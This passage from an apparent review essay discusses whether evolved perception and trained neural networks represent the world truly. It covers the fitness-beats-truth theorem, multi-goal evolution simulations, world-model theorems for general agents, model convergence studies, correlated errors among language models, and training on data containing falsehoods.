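The orbit network was trained only to predict positions, which it could do without representing force. It might have needed to represent force if it had been trained on more tasks. A distinction that is useless for one goal may matter a lot for another, so a system with many goals may have to represent more of the world accurately.

Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this in the case of evolution. Natural selection resembles training in that it favours success, however an animal achieves it. The psychologist Donald Hoffman concludes that our perceptions are mostly not true. He compares them to the icons on a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and in a corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither. According to his "interface theory of perception", physical objects, and even space and time, are useful icons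 of this kind.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Hoffman's main mathematical argument is a theorem that he and others proved. In the set-up of Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, an animal chooses between options whose true state w it can't see. It gets only a signal x from each. Evolution has built in how common each state is, how likely each state is to produce each signal, and the payoff f(w) of each state. Bayes' theorem then gives P(w | x), the probability of each state after a signal. The theorem compares two strategies:

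- **Truth.** For each signal, find the single most probable state. Choose the signal whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- **Fitness-only.** Choose the signal with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum over all states of P(w | x) × f(w).

Prakash and colleagues illustrate this with three foods:

| | Food A | Food B | Food C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
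| Chance of producing signal 1 (otherwise signal 2) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Payoff | 20 | 4 | 3 |

After signal 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. After signal 2, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The truth strategy therefore treats signal 1 as food B and signal 2 as food C, and chooses signal 1. But the expected payoffs are

signal 1: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5

signal 2: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6

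The fitness-only strategy chooses signal 2 because it is more likely to be the rare but very valuable food A.

The fitness-only strategy chooses the signal with the highest expected payoff, so the truth strategy can at best tie. The theorem also estimates how often truth loses. With n possible signals, fitness-only drives truth to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities. That is a third for four signals and 90% for 21. The proof gets this figure by counting pairs of top-ranked signals as if the two strategies' rankings were independent. But the most probable state has the largest weight in the expected payoff, so both strategies will often rank the same signal first. The figure therefore deserves much less confidence than the basic result that truth can at best tie.

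The "truth" strategy is oddly named, because it acts on its best guess about the world and ignores every other possibility. The fitness-only strategy, as defined, uses the whole distribution P(w | x). This is a belief state of the kind that Shai, Marzen and colleagues found in transformers, and it contains more information about the world than the best guess does. Hoffman could reply that evolution might build in a preference for signal 2 without the animal representing any probabilities. That is possible, but the theorem gives no reason to think so, because an animal with the built-in preference would make the same choices as one that represented the probabilities.

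### A frog with one goal or two

The simulations that inspired the theorem test something more relevant to world models, which is how an animal should group states when it has only a few signals. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. Suppose pools come in four equally common levels of saltiness, and add a second goal, hunting prey that live in the saltier pools:

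| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for laying eggs | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Payoff for hunting | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the frog has only two signals and cares only about eggs, signalling "low" for levels 1 and 2 and "high" for levels 3 and 4 doesn't help it choose a pool, because the average payoff is 2.5 either way. Signalling "middle" for levels 2 and 3 and "extreme" for levels 1 and 4 separates payoffs of 4 from payoffs of 1. A frog that chooses between two random pools then gets 3.25 on average instead of 2.5. This illustrates Hoffman's point, because the frog does better with signals that don't show whether a pool is salty or fresh.

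For hunting, "low" and "high" now separate payoffs of 1 from payoffs of 4, and "middle" and "extreme" are worthless. The four levels have payoff pairs of (1, 1), (4, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 4), so no two levels have the same payoffs for both goals. A frog with four signals could get 3.25 at both tasks by giving each level its own signal.

But if the frog still has only two signals and each goal comes up half the time, its average payoff is 2.875 whether the signals mean "low" and "high" or "middle" and "extreme". The payoff is also the same if one signal marks any single level and the other covers the rest. The second goal makes finer distinctions useful, but it doesn't make a frog with only two signals any more truthful.

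### Beetles and evolving colours

Martínez used a similar pair of goals to argue against Hoffman in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). He models a bark beetle that chooses among three trees by the strength of their odour. The strength ranges from 0 to 1, and the beetle perceives it as one of four signals. A set of signals is "truth-preserving" if a higher signal always means a stronger odour. With a single payoff curve that peaks at an odour strength of 0.5, the average payoff is 0.48 for the best truth-preserving signals and 0.67 for the best interface.

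Martínez then makes the best odour depend on the colour of the bark, which the beetle can see. The payoff peaks at an odour of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark. Truth-preserving signals now yield a payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the better of the two interfaces he tries.

Part of this gap comes from how the beetle uses its signals. With truth-preserving signals, it prefers weak odours on dark bark and strong ones on light bark, but with the interfaces it ranks the four signals the same way on both. A beetle that could rank them differently on each bark would do much better with an interface. Odours of 0.05 and 0.35, for example, are equally good on dark bark and almost worthless on light bark, so confusing them does little harm. If the four signals mean "near 0.2", "near 0.8", "some other weak odour" and "some other strong odour", a beetle using the best ranking for each bark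 scores about 0.65. The second context therefore forces the beetle to tell weak odours from strong ones, but creates little pressure to put all odours in order.

Berke and colleagues let perceptual strategies evolve instead of choosing them by hand. In their simulations, a resource comes in 11 quantities, and an animal sees each quantity as either red or green. Each simulation starts with 1,000 animals with random colour schemes. An animal makes 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 options. For each choice, it works out which colour has the higher expected payoff for its current goal and picks an option of that colour. Animals with higher total payoffs have more offspring, which inherit their colour scheme with occasional mutations. A scheme counts as veridical, or true to the world, if a single boundary separates the red quantities from the green ones.

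An animal can change which colour it prefers when its goal changes, but not its colour scheme. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is similarly inflexible. People still see the two lines of the Müller–Lyer illusion as unequal after measuring them.

They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals:

| Number of possible goals | Simulations in which a veridical scheme became the most common |
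|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

How different the goals are matters more than how many there are. With just two goals, veridical schemes won about 10% of the time when the goals' payoff curves were almost identical, 91% when the curves overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by only a tenth.

This is good evidence that varied goals can favour accuracy, but "veridical" is a low standard here. With the schemes that usually won, an animal could tell only whether a quantity was in the upper or lower half of the range. The payoff curves were also smooth, so neighbouring quantities had similar payoffs for every goal and it made sense to give them the same colour. Berke and colleagues accept that if payoffs jumped around from one quantity to the next, selection would favour no particular scheme. They defend the smoothness assumption by arguing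 that without it, an animal would have little reason to perceive the quantity at all.

They also note that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than goals could devote a separate interface to each goal. This exception could matter for large neural networks, which have thousands of internal dimensions and can process the same input differently depending on the task. The argument applies to these networks only to the extent that their tasks must share representations.

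### What Hoffman can say in reply

Hoffman and Singh (2012) saw "no principled reason why" serving more goals should bring perception closer to the truth, but left the question open pending detailed modelling. Prakash and colleagues later replied to the worry that payoffs change over time. They argue that the truth and fitness-only strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so fitness-only still does at least as well.

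This is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't help the interface theory much. To recalculate expected payoffs for a new goal, an animal must have kept some information about the state of the world. For example, a frog that perceives only "good for eggs" or "bad for eggs" can't work out from that where to hunt.

Another objection is that the simulations never showed accurate perception losing to inaccurate perception. Some critics think Hoffman has misunderstood what representation is. One of them, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, argues in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015) that both the case against veridical perception and the case for the interface theory depend on such mistakes. One of Hoffman's favourite examples is an Australian beetle whose males try to mate with shiny brown beer bottles. Martínez reports Cohen's reply that the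 male may be correctly representing a shiny brown surface. A critic quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) makes a similar point about the simulations. According to this critic, the game was designed to make payoffs and quantities diverge, and the winners represented payoffs accurately while the losers represented quantities accurately, so one accurate representation beat another.

Hoffman and Singh would presumably answer that payoffs are not part of the objective world, since they depend on the organism, its condition and what it is trying to do. But "this pool suits my eggs" can still be true or false. Even when true, it is a very narrow truth that becomes useless when the goal changes, and it may be inadequate even for one goal. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* takes up Barton Anderson's argument that an animal that perceives only how good its salt level is can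 tell that something is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less.

### Which distinctions a set of goals requires

Dalla Riva provides the mathematical model that Hoffman and Singh asked for. A system has one fixed set of signals for all its goals and has to estimate the payoff of each state from them. For any two states, define

distance between w₁ and w₂ = average over goals of [f(w₁) − f(w₂)]²

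If the distance between two states is zero, the system can give them the same signal without loss; otherwise, doing so makes some of its estimates worse. The system can estimate every payoff perfectly only if it has at least one signal for each group of states that its goals distinguish. Adding goals can increase the number of groups but never reduce it. With a single goal, the case Hoffman studied, a signal that tracks only the payoff is enough for perfect estimates.

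For the frog with two equally frequent goals, this distance is 4.5 between neighbouring salt levels and 9 between levels two steps apart. But it is also 4.5 between levels 1 and 4, because they have the same payoff for eggs. By this measure, the four levels form a ring instead of a line. The frog has to distinguish all four, but its payoffs don't show that levels 1 and 4 are at opposite ends of a scale.

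This supports the pragmatist version of the structural view, in which a system learns the relations that matter for what it does. It also limits what we can infer from good performance. Dalla Riva simulated evolution with several families of goals, and the proportion of encodings that kept all states distinct ranged from 0% to 63%, even though the average error was nearly the same throughout. If two states have almost the same payoffs for every goal, confusing them barely reduces the payoff, and selection is too weak to prevent it.

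### Models that are good enough for planning

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has its own version of this argument. Some of these systems plan with an explicit model of how their actions change the world. They estimate how good each state is by repeatedly calculating

new value of state s = expected reward + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, action) × v(s′)

where v(s′) is the current estimate for the next state and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a model "value equivalent" to the real environment if it gives the same results in this calculation, for a given set of value functions v and of policies (rules for choosing actions). A value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the results.

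Suppose a storm leaves a pool equally likely to be at any of the four salt levels. If the only value function is the frog's payoff for eggs, (1, 4, 4, 1), a model only has to give levels 2 and 3 a combined probability of one half. Adding the payoff for hunting, (1, 1, 4, 4), means that levels 3 and 4 must also add up to one half. But a model that gives levels 1 and 3 a probability of one half each satisfies both conditions, even though it wrongly rules out levels 2 and 4.

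So two goals that distinguish every state can still leave the probabilities of those states undetermined. Adding a third value function, such as (1, 4, 1, 4), rules out the false model, under which the function's expected value is 1 instead of the correct 2.5. With all three functions, only the true model remains. *The Value Equivalence Principle* proves the general result that, as the set of policies and functions grows, the set of adequate models shrinks until it contains only a perfect description of the environment.

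Real planners need only some of these functions, and a false model may work better for them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that when capacity is limited, models trained for value equivalence can outperform models trained in the usual way, because they can ignore what is irrelevant to the task. So a developer who cares about one narrow task has a reason to prefer a less complete model.

### What a general agent has to know

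An agent that learns by trial and error may have no explicit model of the world. But Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such an agent is good at achieving enough goals, its behaviour reveals an accurate model.

Their environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them stay the same. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals the agent may have to achieve. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that some action leads from one particular state to another. Then anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can estimate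 P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a machine starts with probability P when someone presses a button. The agent can aim for "the machine starts at most k times in n presses" or "it starts more than k times", and its first move commits it to one. A competent agent will pick the more likely one. We can vary k to find the point where the agent switches, and k/n at that point is an estimate of P that becomes more precise with more presses.

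For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, the bound is:

| Goal depth | Largest possible error in P |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

The bound at depth 2 is uninformative, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The failure rate matters less than one might expect, since an agent that fails half the time still has a bound of 0.10 at depth 101. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.01 is about 0.014, so the agent might treat an event that happens once in a hundred times as if it never happened.

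Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a transition model if it must achieve every goal with its next action. Even if it behaves perfectly, its choices don't limit what any individual transition probability could be, because it only has to pick the action most likely to work, not estimate how likely that action is to work. This doesn't mean that next-token predictors lack world models, since they output probabilities directly instead of choosing actions.

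The theorem makes a strong assumption that the agent does reasonably well at every goal of a certain kind. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could achieve.

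The theorem shows less about the inside of the agent than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues extract the model by asking the agent to pursue many specially designed goals and analysing its choices. They do not apply a simple function to its internal activity, as Li and colleagues' definition requires, and they say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Hidden variables and changed conditions

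The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, which is a more serious limitation for realists. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be equally flexible. If the environment is just the weather station's log, their theorem implies only that a general agent knows how the log behaves. If the environment also includes the air temperature, the theorem assumes that the agent can already see it.

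An earlier theorem does cover variables that the agent can't observe. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that an agent that adapts optimally to a large enough range of distribution shifts (changes in conditions) must have learned the causal relations among the variables that affect its success, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its causal model may be wrong by an amount proportional to the shortfall.

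The proof again relies on points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether there will be ice on the pond, and a freezing night produces ice with probability 0.8. Now suppose that, with probability q, someone heats the pond, which guarantees no ice. The overall chance of ice is 0.8 × (1 − q). An optimal agent that knows q switches its bet from "ice" to "no ice" when that chance falls below one half, at q = 0.375. Its switching point therefore shows that it knew the original figure of 0.8.

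This kind of robustness requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment does. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, as with the video games and the aggression. The agent would need to know this to adapt when someone intervenes on one of them.

As long as the weather station keeps its old thermometer, any payoff that depends on the air temperature also depends on the reading. An agent could forecast ice, fog and heating demand, and each new goal might force it to distinguish temperatures more finely, but none would force it to separate the air temperature from the thermometer's reading. Replacing the thermometer would, because the same reading would then call for a different bet on ice. To handle both new thermometers and cold spells correctly, an agent would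 have to treat them as different kinds of change.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts and bets. It also assumes that the agent uses the right policy for whichever shift has occurred, in the simplest case because someone tells it about the new thermometer. The theorem describes what a robust agent would have to know, but it doesn't show that training on any particular dataset will produce one.

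## Do separately trained models converge, and would that show truth?

If training on many tasks pushes a network towards representing the world's real variables, networks trained separately on different data should develop similar representations. Researchers can check for this similarity without knowing the real variables, which makes it an attractive test for large models. Some realists about science make a parallel claim, called convergent realism, that successive theories are getting closer to the truth.

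### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and networks trained on different shadows supposedly come to represent the same things behind them.

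Two networks may have no neurons in common, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model. The score is

alignment = average over items of (neighbours that both models pick) / 10

If a lighthouse's ten nearest pictures and ten nearest captions have two items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.2.

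Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better were also more aligned with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the highest alignment between vision and language was only about 0.16, where chance would give 0.01 and identical neighbourhoods would give 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

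They suggest three causes of convergence:

1. **Many tasks.** Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models with more tasks have fewer ways to differ.
2. **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
3. **Simplicity.** Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

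Each of these could lead models to agree on representations that aren't true. The best representation for a set of tasks need not be true beyond those tasks, and networks that share a preference for simplicity may all make the same oversimplification, like the one Shai and colleagues found in their transformers.

### Similarity that comes from size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more similar just because they are larger. One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a network's internal activity. Researchers often measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activity. For two unrelated sets of random noise with n items and d dimensions, linear CKA is roughly

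d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, this is 0.5 for networks with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.89 for networks with 8,192. The same effect inflates scores for real activity, even though it isn't pure noise. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on width.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper network's best match will tend to be higher even if all the matches are accidental.

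Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they had a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(actual score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the actual score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2.

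Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' set-up. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on distances or overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so their results leave some room for global convergence.

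### Neighbours among millions of pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the local result is weaker than it sounds. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% or so, and many aren't very similar to it. A vision model and a language model might both match a car with the only other car in the collection. If there were thousands of cars, the vision model might match it with one in the same pose, and the language model with one of the same make.

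They kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the collection:

| Items in the collection | Alignment, ten neighbours | Alignment, one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score of 0.008 is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million, but most of the remaining matches in the examples they examined were near-duplicate pictures that their filter had missed. The drop isn't inevitable in a large collection, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Alignment between vision and language also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the ten nearest neighbours. The neighbourhoods that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration were similarly coarse.

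The trend with capability also seems to have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, in the original set-up. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average alignment for every model. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

Vision and language models may agree weakly because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Longer captions did improve agreement, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. With detailed captions, vision and language models agreed about the overall ordering of distances only 51–58% as well as two good vision models did, though they agreed much better about broad categories.

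This is evidence against the claim that all models will converge on one representation, and it fits the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis better. It is not evidence that either kind of model is wrong, just as the difference between bees' colour vision and ours is not evidence that either is wrong.

Newer evidence for convergence comes from how models use their representations. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language models mostly match after a single rotation. The paper also takes a word's direction from a text-only model, rotates it and adds it to a vision–language model's representation of one image region, which changes the object the second model reports there. This is better evidence than similarity alone,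 because the matched directions affect the output. But vision–language models also learn from text, so the experiment doesn't show that models converge when trained on entirely separate data. And since the directions correspond to words and image categories, the match is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that models share categories but differ on finer details.

### How agreement can be evidence of truth

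If several witnesses who have never met describe the same unusual car leaving a robbery, the car probably existed, because they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake by coincidence. But if they had all read the same newspaper report, their agreement would add very little to the evidence in that report. The argument from convergence to truth likewise depends on the models' errors being independent.

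Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first, and each model is right 80% of the time. The last column of this table assumes a one-in-five chance that all the models took their answer from a single source, which is also right 80% of the time, and a four-in-five chance that the models are independent.

| Models that all agree | Odds they are right, if independent | Odds they are right, if they may share a source |
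|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 100 | more than 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 4 to 1 |

When models may share a source, unanimous agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence for an answer than agreement among three. A hundred independent models that are each wrong a fifth of the time would almost never all agree, so if they do, they almost certainly shared a source. Their answer is then only as reliable as that source.

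Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

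Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and independent people would often fall for the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result for accurate models, which would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. But errors are correlated in forecasting too, where nobody writes tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves

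(1 + 2r) / 3

of the variance of the error. That is 85% for these models and 47% for people with a correlation of 0.2.

A majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote those that were right.

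### What the models have in common

These studies compare answers, and models with similar representations could still give different answers. But the likely causes of shared errors also apply to representations. Models learn from much of the same internet text, most are transformers, and people chose the categories and tasks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers' preference for human-like systems may cause some of the convergence.

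Architecture alone can make models' representations very similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike. Width inflates CKA, so both figures may be too high, but a comparison of trained models still needs an untrained baseline. The same study found that trained models' representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. We would expect the opposite if similarity were a reliable sign of being right.

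If we trained a hundred networks on the weather station's log, they would all predict a reading of 20 at three o'clock. Their agreement would be excellent evidence about the log but no evidence that the thermometer is accurate. To learn the actual air temperature, we would need networks trained on other instruments.

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this by comparing how models represent the same galaxies seen by different telescopes. The study tested eleven families of models, most of which had learned mainly from everyday images, and used linear probes for each galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift (which indicates distance). Larger models generally encoded these properties better. Models that encoded them better also placed more of the same galaxies near each other in their representations, but the overall geometry of those representations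 was not more similar. This held even between images and spectra, which record how a galaxy's light is spread over wavelengths and share almost no low-level statistics with images.

This is some of the best evidence that agreement and accuracy can increase together, because the researchers compared the models with physical measurements as well as with each other. There were exceptions, such as DINOv3, a vision model whose larger versions became less like the average model. The physical measurements are themselves astronomers' estimates, which depend on accepted theories of how galaxies shine.

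### Word statistics and their causes

Even if models converge, we still have to ask what they converge on. Huh and colleagues answer this mathematically for an idealised case. They consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated times. Its best possible representation gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

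Suppose "ski" and "December" each appear in one passage in 100, and both appear in one passage in 2,500. That is four times the rate we would expect if they were unrelated, so the first term is log 4, or about 1.39. If pictures and words both correspond one-to-one with events in the world, the pictures of two events co-occur as often as the words for them, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same similarities.

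*Reality and Practice* accepts this mathematics but argues that the Platonic interpretation doesn't follow from it. The formula depends only on how often things occur together in the data. The paper draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to treat categories as useful compressions, and says that vision and language match because human practice, under physical constraints, links them. On this view, models are converging on how people currently use words and pictures, and that use can change.

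The weather station example supports part of this criticism. Because each air temperature corresponds to exactly one reading, the formula gives the same similarities for temperatures as for readings.

Realists can reply that the statistics have causes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the researchers prove that this regularity produces a circle in simple word-embedding models. When they removed all the co-occurrences between months, the circle still appeared, with the months in the right order. The time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary, including words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane". A handful of strongly seasonal words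 was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seven" did not recover it.

This seems a good reply to the idea that word statistics are only about words. Snow falls more in some months, which is part of why people write about skiing in December. But the world can also cause a statistic through people's false beliefs. Astrologers wrongly describe Scorpios as intense, so "Scorpio" and "intense" will appear together more often than they would by chance, and every model trained on enough of this text could learn the association.

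Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in the dark, so correlation doesn't settle whether it represents dogs or "a dog or a badly lit horse". Finding the same correlations in a second system doesn't help, because that system has the same ambiguity. Landau and Keren would accept a more modest hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

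### When one model's variables translate into another's

Two models might also represent the same facts differently, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one predictor's hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of another's. The answer matters for translating a model's categories into ours.

In their set-up, two predictors assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, such as the first and second 500 rolls of a loaded die. Each predictor has a hidden variable that explains all the dependence between the two parts. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

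- **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the variable from either part alone.

The die's bias approximately satisfies both. If you know the bias, the first 500 rolls don't help you predict the rest, and you can estimate the bias quite well from either set of 500. The temperature of a gas is another example. Distant regions of the gas are nearly independent given the temperature, and you can find the temperature by measuring any one region.

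The theorem is that the first predictor's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second uses, if and only if the first's is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because the second predictor could use the first part of the data as its hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold in that case, the first predictor's variable must be computable from the first part alone, and by the same reasoning from the second part alone. Redundancy is also sufficient, because any information that appears in both parts must be contained in whatever explains their dependence. If both predictors use natural latents, each variable can be computed from the other.

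The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that any variable that explains the dependence between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

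Natural latents don't always exist. If two thermometers each take one noisy reading, neither reading determines the air temperature, so it fails the redundancy condition. With many readings from each thermometer, it would come much closer to satisfying the condition. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, so a network could contain a natural latent encoded in too complicated a way for a simple probe to find.

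Most importantly for realists, the theorem requires the two predictors to agree with each other but doesn't require either to be right about the world. If one network trained on the weather station's log stores 20 and another stores 18, adding or subtracting two converts one number into the other. Like Klindt and colleagues' theorem, this one gives no reason to think the networks store the air temperature rather than the station's reading.

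## What models learn when data or rewards contain falsehoods

Suppose a weather station's thermometer is always wrong by the same two degrees, and the clerk who copies the readings sometimes misreads the dial at random. A model trained on these records can learn the thermometer's error because it follows a rule, but it can't predict the clerk's mistakes. If most falsehoods in training data are like the clerk's mistakes, learning to predict might favour the truth even though the training score doesn't measure truth.

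### The argument from simplicity

As with Dennett's patterns of dots, a lower loss means a shorter description of the data, provided we also count the length of the rules. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The rules of algebra generate all the correct answers, so a learner only needs to store those rules. If each wrong answer is a random choice among 12 possibilities, specifying it takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, or about 18,000 bits for the whole set. But if the wrong answers all come from one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, the learner can store that rule instead. A learner that favours short descriptions should therefore learn the truth more easily than scattered errors, but no more easily than an equally simple false system.

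This argument has a gap, because simplicity can favour truth only in models that fall short of the best possible prediction, as all real models do. Half of the answers are wrong, whether or not the errors are scattered, so the model with the lowest possible loss gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 50%. A model that gives it 59% on average has an extra loss of at least 0.016 per answer.

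### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the argument by training transformers from scratch on problems like these. The main measure is

share = P(correct answer) / [P(correct answer) + total P(all wrong answers the error generator could produce)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%. The table also gives the result of the usual pairwise test, which checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer.

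| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise test | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest model favoured correct answers only modestly over random errors, and no model favoured correct answers over a consistent false rule. Scores in the false-rule comparison were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false rule's solutions were shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

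The pairwise test makes the effect look about four times as large as it is. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and splits the rest equally among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the correct answer scores higher in every comparison, even though right and wrong answers get equal total probability. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on two false rules instead of one, its pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct answer's share of the probability stayed at about 48%.

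Small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in their training data, so their low shares don't show that they gave errors more probability than correct answers. In a related arithmetic experiment with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

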